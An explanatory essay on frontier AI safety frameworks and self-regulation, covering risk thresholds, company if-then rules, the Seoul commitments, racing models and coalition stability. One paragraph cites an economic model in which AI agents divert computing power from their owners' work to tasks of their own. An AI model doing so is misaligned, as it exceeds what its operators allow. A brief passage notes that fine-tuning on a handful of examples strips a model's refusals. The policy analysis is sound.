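# The limits of AI industry self-regulation: who sets the risk thresholds, and who stays outside them

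## What a risk threshold is and who decides it

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence publish safety frameworks, which set out how dangerous their own models may become before the company adds protections, restricts access or stops work. These frameworks are a form of self-regulation because companies write, apply and enforce the rules themselves, individually or through an industry body. The most important frameworks come from frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train models at or near the highest current capability. These frameworks mainly cover severe harms: help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems speeding up AI research so much that people can no longer supervise it.

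Most frameworks set a threshold in advance and state what the company will do when a model crosses it. At present, the company usually chooses both what the threshold measures and how high it is.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a developer will accept. Other industries have used such limits for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, a comparable limit might cap the rise in the chance that cybercriminals use a model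 to cause a given amount of economic damage.

A capability threshold is a stated ability, such as helping a beginner make a known pathogen, that triggers safeguards once a model has it. It stands in for a risk threshold. Koessler and colleagues wrote that in 2024 no frontier company appeared to have a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, and that the companies that had set thresholds had based them on capabilities.

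The reason is mostly practical. A company can test what a model is able to do before releasing it. Risk depends in addition on facts outside the model, such as how many people want to cause harm, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set out the arithmetic for misuse. For each route of attack, the expected harm in a year is

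E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success. The harm that a model adds is the difference between this product with AI and without it, summed over all routes. Take some invented figures: 1,000 attempts a year, a 2 per cent success rate and $5 million of damage per success give an expected harm of $100 million. If a model lifts the success rate to 3 per cent, the figure becomes $150 million, and the model has added $50 million. A risk threshold would cap that added amount. A capability test bears mainly on P, and the company has to estimate N and h by other means.

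Risk also depends on how a company releases a model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the result by a factor that falls when only vetted customers have access and can rise when the company publishes the model's trained parameters. AI risk estimates still have much weaker evidence behind them than those in aviation. Anterola and colleagues chose the values in their cyber calculation for illustration, and they judged the evidence in biology too thin to support any number.

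Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how a capability could lead to harm, and then set the capability threshold at the point where the estimated risk would exceed the acceptable level. Day-to-day decisions would rest mainly on the capability threshold, because it is easier to check. A company that skips the first step may set a capability threshold that is too lenient or too strict. Companies in 2024 seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and much less how likely the harm was, which pushes towards excessive caution. Without a stated level of acceptable risk, an outside reader cannot tell which error a company has made.

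### How an if-then rule works

A capability threshold is a company's promise to take a specified action if a model has a specified capability. The biology rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example because OpenAI spells out each part.

OpenAI tests its models during development and before release, using methods meant to bring out their full ability. It compares the results with its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it gives people with basic technical training "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known biological agent, meaning help beyond what they could achieve with the tools available in 2021. If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must protect it with security controls and must have safeguards against misuse in place before anyone outside the company can use it. OpenAI has promised not to deploy the model without these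 safeguards.

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is higher and has heavier consequences. In biology, a model reaches it if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help when connected to laboratory equipment. Under its own rules, OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or release when the required safeguards are not in place.

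Tests often don't show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule out, from their own tests, that new models might help someone create a biological weapon. All three reported adding stronger security, deployment limits and real-time monitoring as a precaution. OpenAI has since cited June 2025, when its models were approaching the High biology threshold, as a case in which the framework guided its decisions. This is evidence in favour of self-regulation, but it comes largely from the companies themselves.

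The rule also leaves a good deal to judgement. Somebody must decide how much help is "meaningful" and whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the standard OpenAI set itself. Two careful people could disagree about the same test result.

### Origin of the frameworks

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks.

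In May 2024, sixteen companies made this practice an international commitment by agreeing to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The companies also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

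The commitments set no figure or common line for what counts as an "intolerable" risk. A company may define its thresholds by model capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards in place, the context in which a model is used or other factors. It should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and explain how it chose the thresholds. *New voluntary commitments*, an early comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the agreement as unusually concrete but said it does not settle the parts that matter most, which are where the thresholds lie and whether the safeguards are good enough.

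Four more companies joined later. By December 2025 twelve had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six signatories that had published no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI.

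### Who sets the limit, measures against it and judges the result

OpenAI wrote its own risk thresholds and runs the tests. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own managers and specialists, reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject these recommendations and makes the final decision, while a committee of the company's board oversees the process. Outside experts may contribute at several points, but the framework gives none of them a veto. The Seoul commitments also leave the judgment to companies, which promised to proceed only if they assess that the remaining risk is below the threshold.

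The company can also change its thresholds. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards. Revision can be justified, since the science is young and a rule from 2023 may be wrong, but the company that wrote the rule decides what counts as an improvement. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed cyberattacks as a possible danger whose threshold was still to be determined. Anterola and colleagues report that version 3.0 dropped the category without resolving the question. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its own framework in August 2026, after a new model, Astra, had come close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* its own finding that Astra had met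 that threshold.

Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. Many tests are proprietary, and companies base their thresholds on different things. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on the expected additional harm, whereas OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so the same model could cross OpenAI's High threshold and stay below Google DeepMind's. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed the twelve documents, concludes that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks were fuller by July 2026, but that some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision authority.

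In older hazardous industries, by contrast, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, found this in all four industries it compared: nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. The company has to show that its product meets the standard, and inspectors check. American nuclear operators, for example, must show that the risk of reactor core damage is below one in 10,000 per reactor-year. Governments often introduced these arrangements late, after accidents. The United States introduced safety procedures for federally owned dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed.

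Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set AI risk thresholds, because the choice requires value judgments about how much benefit justifies how much danger, how much money to spend on prevention and how to treat uncertainty. The people who bear the danger are also mostly not the company's customers or shareholders. Thresholds can differ greatly depending on who sets them. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, though it says its safeguards also address many smaller harms. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act start at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than one billion dollars in damage.

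Governments have so far made little use of this authority. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 countries agreed at Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds. Almost a year later, METR (2025) still found no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, but lets them set the thresholds. OpenAI, itself a developer, proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026).

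### Signatories and outsiders

A signatory is a company or state that has accepted an agreement. An outsider is any actor the agreement does not bind in practice, not just one that declined to sign. Outsiders come in four kinds.

A refuser never joins the agreement. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers, were not among the twenty Seoul signatories on METR's list in December 2025. A leaver joins and then withdraws. For example, a company might accept the Seoul commitments, then announce that they no longer apply to it after a rival releases a stronger model. A secret violator stays in the agreement but breaks it without telling the others, for example by reporting that it completed a dangerous-capability test it had skipped.

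The uncontrolled user is harder to classify, because the developer may not have broken any promise. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can run or alter it and nobody can recall it. A person who downloads such a model and trains away its refusals is not bound by any agreement its developer signed. Such training takes little effort. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which further training on fewer than 100 examples reversed the effects of techniques designed to remove harmful knowledge from a model.

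These four groups call for different remedies. Governments can see a refuser or a leaver and put pressure on it. Finding a secret violator takes inspection, and the only reliable time to deal with an uncontrolled user is before the developer publishes the weights. The signatories without a framework don't fit neatly into any of the four groups, because they remain in the Seoul agreement but have published no threshold that anyone could hold them to.

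### Three claims about self-regulation

The case against leaving these limits to companies rests on three claims, and each could turn out to be false.

One claim is that companies set voluntary limits low, meaning that they accept more risk, or wait for a more dangerous ability before acting, than the people exposed to the danger would choose. Anterola and colleagues describe how this could happen when one company adopts a weaker trigger and its competitors come under pressure to match it. It would count against the claim if companies' thresholds were as strict as those that regulators or independent experts choose for the same hazard, or if companies regularly added safeguards before a danger was certain, as three did over biological weapons in 2025. Any such comparison needs a standard from outside the company, which is hard to find because there is no agreed acceptable level of risk.

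Another claim is that companies weaken self-regulation when it reduces their profits. Keeping a promise that barely affects profits is weak evidence either way. The claim would be much weaker if companies repeatedly held back valuable models, or accepted lasting expenses, while rivals pressed ahead and no law compelled them to do so. A loosened rule does not necessarily support the claim, because the company may have learned that the danger was smaller than it feared. It also matters when the rule changed, what else could explain the change, and whether restraint was profitable all along because it protected the company from lawsuits or lost customers.

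The remaining claim is that outsiders undo the restraint of signatories, leaving total harm about where it would have been without any agreement. Frontier developers say much the same. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind expects its framework to reduce risk effectively for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". The underlying problem is free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any. Marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what rival models or other tools already make possible, creates a further difficulty. OpenAI takes it into account, and a rule based on it alone would loosen whenever a competitor released something dangerous. Companies have an interest in this argument, since it excuses them from acting alone. Evidence against the claim would be an agreement that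 clearly reduced total harm while important actors stayed outside it, or outsiders so far behind that the signatories' restraint gained useful time.

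## Economic models of why companies set lenient limits

A company can choose a lenient risk threshold even when it has judged the danger correctly. It may bear only part of the harm, want to prevent a stricter law, fear losing a race, or disregard dangers that a rival would create anyway. Economists and AI researchers have modelled how these factors would affect a profit-seeking company under stated assumptions, but AI developers may not fit those assumptions.

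### Harm the company does not pay for

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a model (the figures are invented). Release earns the company $2 billion and is worth $10 billion to society, including the company's share. An accident would cost society $500 billion, but the company can lose at most $20 billion, because that is all it owns. Suppose the benefits arrive even if there is an accident, and that the company and society each weigh an accident by multiplying their own loss by its probability, p.

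The company gains from release as long as

p × $20 billion < $2 billion, which means p < 10 per cent.

Society gains only as long as

p × $500 billion < $10 billion, which means p < 2 per cent.

At a risk of 5 per cent, the company expects to come out $1 billion ahead, while society expects to lose $15 billion.

The company counts a fifth of the benefit and a twenty-fifth of the harm, so its limit is five times too high. If it could lose $100 billion, its limit would be 2 per cent, the same as society's. If it had to pay the full $500 billion, its limit would be only 0.4 per cent, and it would hold back some models that society would want. A company's limit is therefore too lenient only when the company bears a smaller share of the harm than of the benefit. That is likely for catastrophes that cost far more than the company owns, and much less likely for small accidents that it can pay for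 in full.

Legal scholars call a company "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay for all the damage it causes. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies the idea to AI legal services, citing the legal economist Steven Shavell's argument that such parties will disregard any liability beyond their assets. A court can order a company to pay more than it has, but as Cristian Trout noted in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), the company's solvency usually limits what it actually pays.

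Companies can also leave harm out of their decisions because it falls on people who never sue. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that deploys AI agents which attackers might take over. The firm may deploy less AI than it would without the threat of attack, because a breach hurts the firm too. But part of the damage spreads to customers, partners and critical infrastructure, so even a visibly cautious firm may set too lenient a limit and deploy more AI than society would want.

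Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which AI agents divert computing power from their owners' work to tasks of their own, and more diversion makes an economy-wide loss more likely. Each investor takes the probability of that loss as given, since one investor barely changes it. In an economy with one sector, investors can therefore build too much AI capacity, and a small coordinated cut would make people better off. In Pinter's two-sector example, the market builds too little, because extra AI capacity in one sector makes the other sector's product scarcer and more valuable, which draws that sector's agents back to useful work. So even when every firm ignores a shared danger, the remedy isn't always for every firm to do less.

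The worked example also treats one accident costing $500 billion as no worse than a hundred accidents costing $5 billion each. Regulators are often stricter about large accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear industry's threshold, under which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. A society with that attitude would set its limit below 2 per cent, which would widen the gap between its limit and the company's.

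### Doing just enough to head off a law

Companies may also restrain themselves to avoid regulation. In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model (*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, 2000), companies first choose how far to restrain themselves, and consumers then decide whether to pay the cost of organising and entering politics. If they do, both sides try to influence the rule that the government adopts. Consumers enter politics only if they expect to gain more from a law than their involvement costs them, so companies can keep them out by restraining themselves until the remaining gain is too small.

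Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to the public, and winning it would cost the public $30 million. If companies volunteer measures worth slightly more than $70 million, the law would add less than $30 million and would no longer be worth fighting for. The voluntary limit is weaker than the legal one would have been, but the public is no worse off than if it had fought and won, because it saves the cost of the campaign. The companies avoid a stricter rule and the expense of lobbying against it. Maxwell and colleagues found that, under certain conditions, this kind of self-regulation leaves everyone at least as well off, once the costs of political influence are included.

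How much the companies offer depends on how easily the public can organise. If the campaign cost $80 million, measures worth just over $20 million would prevent it, and if it cost more than $100 million, the companies would not need to offer anything. Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in data on toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that firms reduced their releases as membership increased. The people at risk from an advanced AI model are scattered, and many don't know that they are at risk. Organising them is probably expensive, which would allow companies to prevent a campaign with modest promises.

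The favourable result also requires the public to know what the voluntary measures are worth. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested responses to such measures in experiments with voters, activists and government officials (*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*). Fairly modest environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, especially when every company in an industry took part. In the team's simulations, supporters of regulation prevailed in 68 per cent of cases when companies did nothing, 16 per cent when many adopted shallow measures, and 4 per cent when many adopted deep ones (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2019).

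In those simulations, companies got most of the political benefit by acting together, and stricter measures added fairly little. An industry that mainly wanted to avoid a law would therefore sign up many companies and keep their promises light. However, the experiments concerned environmental programmes, and people may respond differently to AI. Lyon and Maxwell, two of the economists behind the original model, also produced a less favourable one. *Astroturf* found that self-regulation can reduce how much officials learn from which interest groups lobby against a policy and which stay quiet.

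### Racing

A race can lower safety even when every competitor fully accounts for the harm it would suffer in a disaster. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for weak capability by cutting safety. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, which is in effect the winner's risk threshold.

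A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which are 1/n of the total. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

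s × e / μ = 1 / n, which gives s = μ / (e × n), with a maximum of 1.

More teams mean less safety because each team is less likely to win anyway, and so has less to lose by taking a risk. More enmity between teams also lowers safety. A higher μ raises safety because capability then matters more to who wins, and a team gains less by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues repeat the calculation for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table below gives the probability of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when μ is 2.

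| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take bigger risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team takes only as many safety precautions as its lead over the second team allows, so the winner of a close race takes few.

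Adding competitors can reduce the risk of disaster when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to take risks. With μ at 10 and full enmity, going from two teams to five reduces the probability of disaster from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent.

The result on information assumes that teams choose their safety level only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time and observe each other. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and once the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. At low levels of risk, racing is the only outcome in which neither firm would want to change its strategy. At intermediate levels, restraint is also such an outcome, and at high levels it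 is the only one. Hiding capabilities makes restraint harder in this model, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. Firms here use information to respond to a rival's moves, while the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model uses it to judge how much safety it must give up to win.

Openness has a drawback even when firms can respond. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found that if firms are unsure whether a rival would ever stop, quicker detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

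Companies would therefore have reason to restrain themselves only if they agree that the danger is great and expect it to reduce their own profits. A harm that kills people outside the industry but leaves the industry running would not give them the same reason.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the danger comes from companies racing for commercial leadership and how much from harm they do not count. In the main scenario, three companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 4 per cent. Racing accounts for 65 per cent of that reduction, and uncounted harm accounts for the rest. In a scenario with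 a 25 per cent risk at full speed, racing accounts for 44 per cent of the reduction.

The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies in the model would race at the assumed speed. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how hard real companies are racing. The finding that both causes matter is more useful. Making companies pay for more of the harm would still leave a good part of the incentive to race.

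There is less behavioural evidence, but it supports the same conclusion. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The first finding resembles the case in which weak teams take the largest risks, though participants in an experiment face none of the pressures on a company's board.

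### Risks a rival would create anyway

Suppose a company counts only marginal risk. Its model has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident, and there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival will release an equally dangerous model anyway. If a second release adds no danger to the first, the company adds risk only in the 20 per cent of cases where the rival doesn't release such a model. It therefore counts its risk as 20 per cent of 10 per cent, or 2 per cent.

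With the earlier figures for society, a release worth $10 billion now seems just acceptable, because 2 per cent of $500 billion is also $10 billion. The true limit has risen from 2 per cent to 10 per cent.

The limit moves only because the company discounted the harm and left the benefit alone. If a rival would release an equivalent model anyway, society would get most of the benefit anyway too. Discounting both sides by 80 per cent gives

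20% × p × $500 billion < 20% × $10 billion, which again means p < 2 per cent.

A company has an obvious reason to discount only the harm, since it gains nothing from a rival's sales. Some of the benefit to society may also be real, for example if competition lowers prices. The case for marginal risk is strongest when a company's model is safer than a rival's and would draw users away from it. Releasing that model could reduce the total danger, but a rule that ignored the rival would forbid it.

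The assumption that a second release adds no danger is just as important. It may be reasonable for information that a criminal needs to obtain only once, but it's wrong for accidents that can start separately in each model. If two models each have an independent 10 per cent risk of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 19 per cent, so the second model adds 9 percentage points. Averaged over the cases where the rival does and does not release, the company's model adds 9.2 percentage points of risk, rather than the 2 the company counted.

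If a disaster would ruin every developer no matter whose model caused it, the discount also leads a company to give less weight to its own losses. In the first example, the company would count only a fifth of its possible $20 billion loss, so its own limit would rise from 10 per cent to 50 per cent.

When several companies reason this way, their forecasts can come true because they act on them. For example, three companies might have equally dangerous models, and each would hold back if it expected the others to. Each puts the chance of a rival's release at 80 per cent, counts its own risk as 2 per cent, and releases, which makes the others' forecasts correct. Each company also estimates for itself how likely its rivals are to release, and a higher estimate gives it more freedom to release its own model.

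Standards can then slip further with each new model. Suppose the most dangerous model on the market has a 10 per cent risk, and every company allows itself to add up to 2 percentage points to the risk already present. One company releases a model at 12 per cent, another starts from that figure and releases at 14, and a third releases at 16. All three have followed their own rule, which would also allow the next company to go to 18. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar ratchet, in which teams keep reducing their precautions in response to one another, but their model reaches an equilibrium. A limit on added risk has no such stopping point unless the company also limits total risk.

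The argument from marginal risk rests on a real problem. In Gan's model, when one company slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk that a rule for everyone would bring. But one company's restraint still removes some of the risk, and a company that treats a rival's release as certain ignores that reduction.

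### Forces that make companies stricter

Liability makes a company stricter when it has enough money at stake and victims can win in court. In the first example, the company would need $100 billion at stake, either in its own assets or through insurance whose price rises with the risk. Victims must also show which company caused the harm. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* describes how providers limit their liability by contract, and how the cost of proving fault and causation keeps many injured users from getting compensation. A person harmed by a criminal who used an AI model would probably find causation even harder to prove.

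Insurance could make companies safer if insurers inspected them and charged careless ones more. It can also make companies less careful, because an insured company has less to fear from an accident. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers could improve safety at frontier AI companies, but probably only if governments required catastrophe cover and designed the requirement carefully. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the conclusion.

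Customers are a strong check on products that might hurt buyers, but Trout finds that market pressure does much less to prevent catastrophic harm to outsiders, which is the kind of harm safety frameworks mostly address. Customers who do care about outsiders must also be able to find out what the company did. Volden and Wiseman (2015), in *Government Standards, Activists, and the Prospects for Self-Regulation*, model a government that sets a standard but can barely enforce it. An activist then decides whether to pay to investigate a firm and tell the market what it did. Reputation works best as a check when investigating is cheap, but investigating AI models is often expensive or requires the company's permission.

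Employees have an advantage here because they can see some of what outsiders can't. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) notes that public protests can make it harder and more expensive for a firm to hire and keep good staff. This pressure should be strongest when skilled people are scarce, know about the danger and can easily move to a safer company. It should be weaker when their pay depends on the company's share price, or when every rival is taking the same risks.

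Lenox also explains that companies start to care about one another's safety when outsiders can't tell careful firms from careless ones. If outsiders can tell, they can punish the careless firms, which gives each firm a reason to improve on its own. Otherwise, one firm's accident damages the whole industry. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the shares of other chemical companies fell as well. Shared blame gives firms a reason to set common standards, but it also encourages free riding, because a firm that spends nothing on safety still benefits from the industry's better reputation.

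A group of firms may still regulate themselves if each expects to lose more from government regulation or public anger than it spends on taking part. This is more likely in an industry with a few large companies, such as frontier AI, because each would bear a large share of the blame. The group also needs a way to penalize members that break the rules. Otherwise, firms with poor records have a reason to join just to improve their reputation. Lenox points out that industry bodies have few punishments available, since competition law restricts boycotts and fines, and a firm facing a penalty can leave.

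## Models of what an outsider does to an agreement

Since the 1990s, economists have modelled how free riding limits agreements, mainly environmental treaties. Countries can free ride because nobody can force them to sign a treaty or stay in one. Economists call an agreement self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. More recent models of AI agreements also include parties that secretly violate them.

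### Why small groups hold together

In one model, ten developers each decide whether to hold back. A developer that holds back lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the payoff of each of the ten, including itself, by 0.4. The only one to hold back would lose 0.6, so none does. If all ten held back, each would gain 10 × 0.4 − 1 = 3.

| Number of signatories | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets |
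|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 3.0 | – |

The table shows what happens if every signatory restrains itself. Signatories decide together whether to do so, and they agree only if it leaves them better off. A group of two would lose by restraining itself, so it would drop the agreement. A group of three would gain. If one of the three left, the other two would stop restraining themselves and the leaver's payoff would fall from 0.2 to zero, so all three stay. In a group of four, a signatory leaves because the other three would continue to restrain themselves and its payoff would rise from 0.6 to 1.2. For the same reason, no outsider wants to join the group of three.

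The three signatories produce a total gain of 9 for the ten developers, compared with 30 if all ten took part. Each outsider gains six times as much as each signatory.

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proved that, in general, the stable number of signatories is the smallest whole number above the ratio of the cost of restraint to the benefit to each actor. Here the ratio is 1 / 0.4 = 2.5, so three developers sign. Under this rule, groups are larger when restraint achieves less. If the benefit were 0.11, all ten developers would sign, but their total gain would be only 1.

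Kolstad (2011), in *Public Goods Agreements with Other-Regarding Preferences*, explains that a group holds together because one exit would make the rest give up. When restraint is very valuable, a few members will continue regardless, so any further member can leave without making the others give up. In Barrett's earlier model, from *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), treaties with many members also achieved little more than countries would have achieved anyway. Even so, the group of three achieves nine times as much as the full group does when the benefit of restraint is weaker.

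### What the result assumes

In the model, all ten developers are identical, each either holds back fully or not at all, and one developer's restraint brings the same benefit however many others hold back. Everyone can see who has joined, and signatories keep their word. Assuming that signatories comply favours cooperation, and it means that cheating is not why the group is small.

The members also cannot credibly threaten to do something they would not want to do when the time came. If ten developers could commit to abandoning restraint forever after one exit, a member that left would lose everything it gained, and all ten would stay. But once one had left, the other nine could still get 2.6 each by continuing their restraint, and would get nothing by abandoning it. They would probably renegotiate, and a developer that foresees this can leave safely.

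Barrett applied the theory only to states and warned against extending it carelessly. Two differences between companies and states matter for AI developers. Companies can sign contracts that courts enforce, which states cannot do, and this makes agreement easier. But where the law forbids companies to cooperate, they may be unable to negotiate openly, which makes agreement harder.

People also cooperate more than the theory predicts. Kolstad describes an experiment in which two players each got 2 if neither cooperated, and a player who defected while the other cooperated got 7. When mutual cooperation gave each player 4, 15 per cent of choices were cooperative. The share rose to 45 per cent when each got 5, and to 70 per cent when each got 6. In other experiments, communication increased cooperation, and repeated play increased free riding. Kolstad also shows that concern for others can shrink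 the stable group, because a smaller group is then willing to carry on without the rest. It is unclear how far these findings apply to governments or company boards.

### Penalties, payments and minimum numbers

In the example, a developer gains 0.6 by leaving any group of more than three. A penalty of 0.7 on every outsider would remove that gain and bring in all ten developers, provided the members were willing to impose it. But penalties usually hurt the actors that impose them. Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a larger temptation to free ride calls for a harsher penalty, which is less credible. The ozone treaty's trade restrictions were credible mainly because members feared that production would otherwise move to countries outside the treaty.

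A penalty is more credible if the other members benefit from it. *How to cooperate in the emissions game and other repeated public good games* proposes that a member that falls short should do more in the next period while the others do correspondingly less. Under certain conditions, no member or group of members then gains by deviating. This suits pollution because a country can offset its excess emissions later, but a developer cannot offset the release of a dangerous model by being careful the following year.

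Side payments to recruit another developer work only if the payers can commit to staying in the agreement. If a fourth developer joins three signatories, the three gain 0.4 each, or 1.2 together, and the newcomer loses 0.6. If each of the three paid it slightly more than 0.2, everybody would be better off. But each payer would then have about 0.4 after the payment and could get 1.2 by leaving. Barrett found that compensation alone has almost no effect on what a self-enforcing agreement can achieve. It is more useful when actors differ, for instance when a poor country would lose from restraint and rich countries would get most of the benefit.

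Requiring a minimum number of members changes the choice more directly. If the agreement takes effect only when all ten sign, a developer that refuses gets nothing instead of 3. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, found that actors who know they are tempted to free ride may choose such a rule to keep themselves from doing so. Again, the rule works only if developers believe it will be kept, and nine willing developers would be better off going ahead without the tenth. Most treaties end up with more members than their minimum, which Barrett takes as a sign that the clause often helps members coordinate but does little to stop free riding.

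Negotiators can also get everyone to sign by asking for less. The members then free ride inside the agreement, each doing too little. The Seoul commitments, which have twenty signatories but no common threshold for intolerable risk, look rather like such an agreement.

### When one actor is enough to cause the harm

In the ten-developer example, the harm from each developer adds up, so each one that holds back removes an equal share of the total. AI-assisted fraud may work roughly like this, but a single careless developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

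If five outsiders each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. The signatories cannot reduce that figure by being more careful themselves.

The signatories can still avoid adding to the risk. If five more developers had run the same risk instead of signing, the yearly chance of at least one disaster would have been 40 per cent. Their restraint lengthens the average wait for the first disaster from about 2.5 years to 4.4, but lowers the chance of one within ten years only from 99 to 92 per cent. Restraint therefore mainly delays disaster, and its value depends on whether anyone uses the time to make the outsiders safer. The calculation assumes that the outsiders fail independently. If all five copied the same flawed design, they would tend to fail together, and the yearly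 chance of at least one disaster would be closer to 5 per cent.

In some cases everyone's protection depends entirely on the least careful actor. Free riding is then much less attractive, because an actor that takes less care also reduces its own protection. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* concludes that identical actors need no agreement, while actors that differ need one that fails unless some of them pay others. With these payments, even an agreement that includes everyone can be stable, although this tends to happen when there is little to gain from cooperating.

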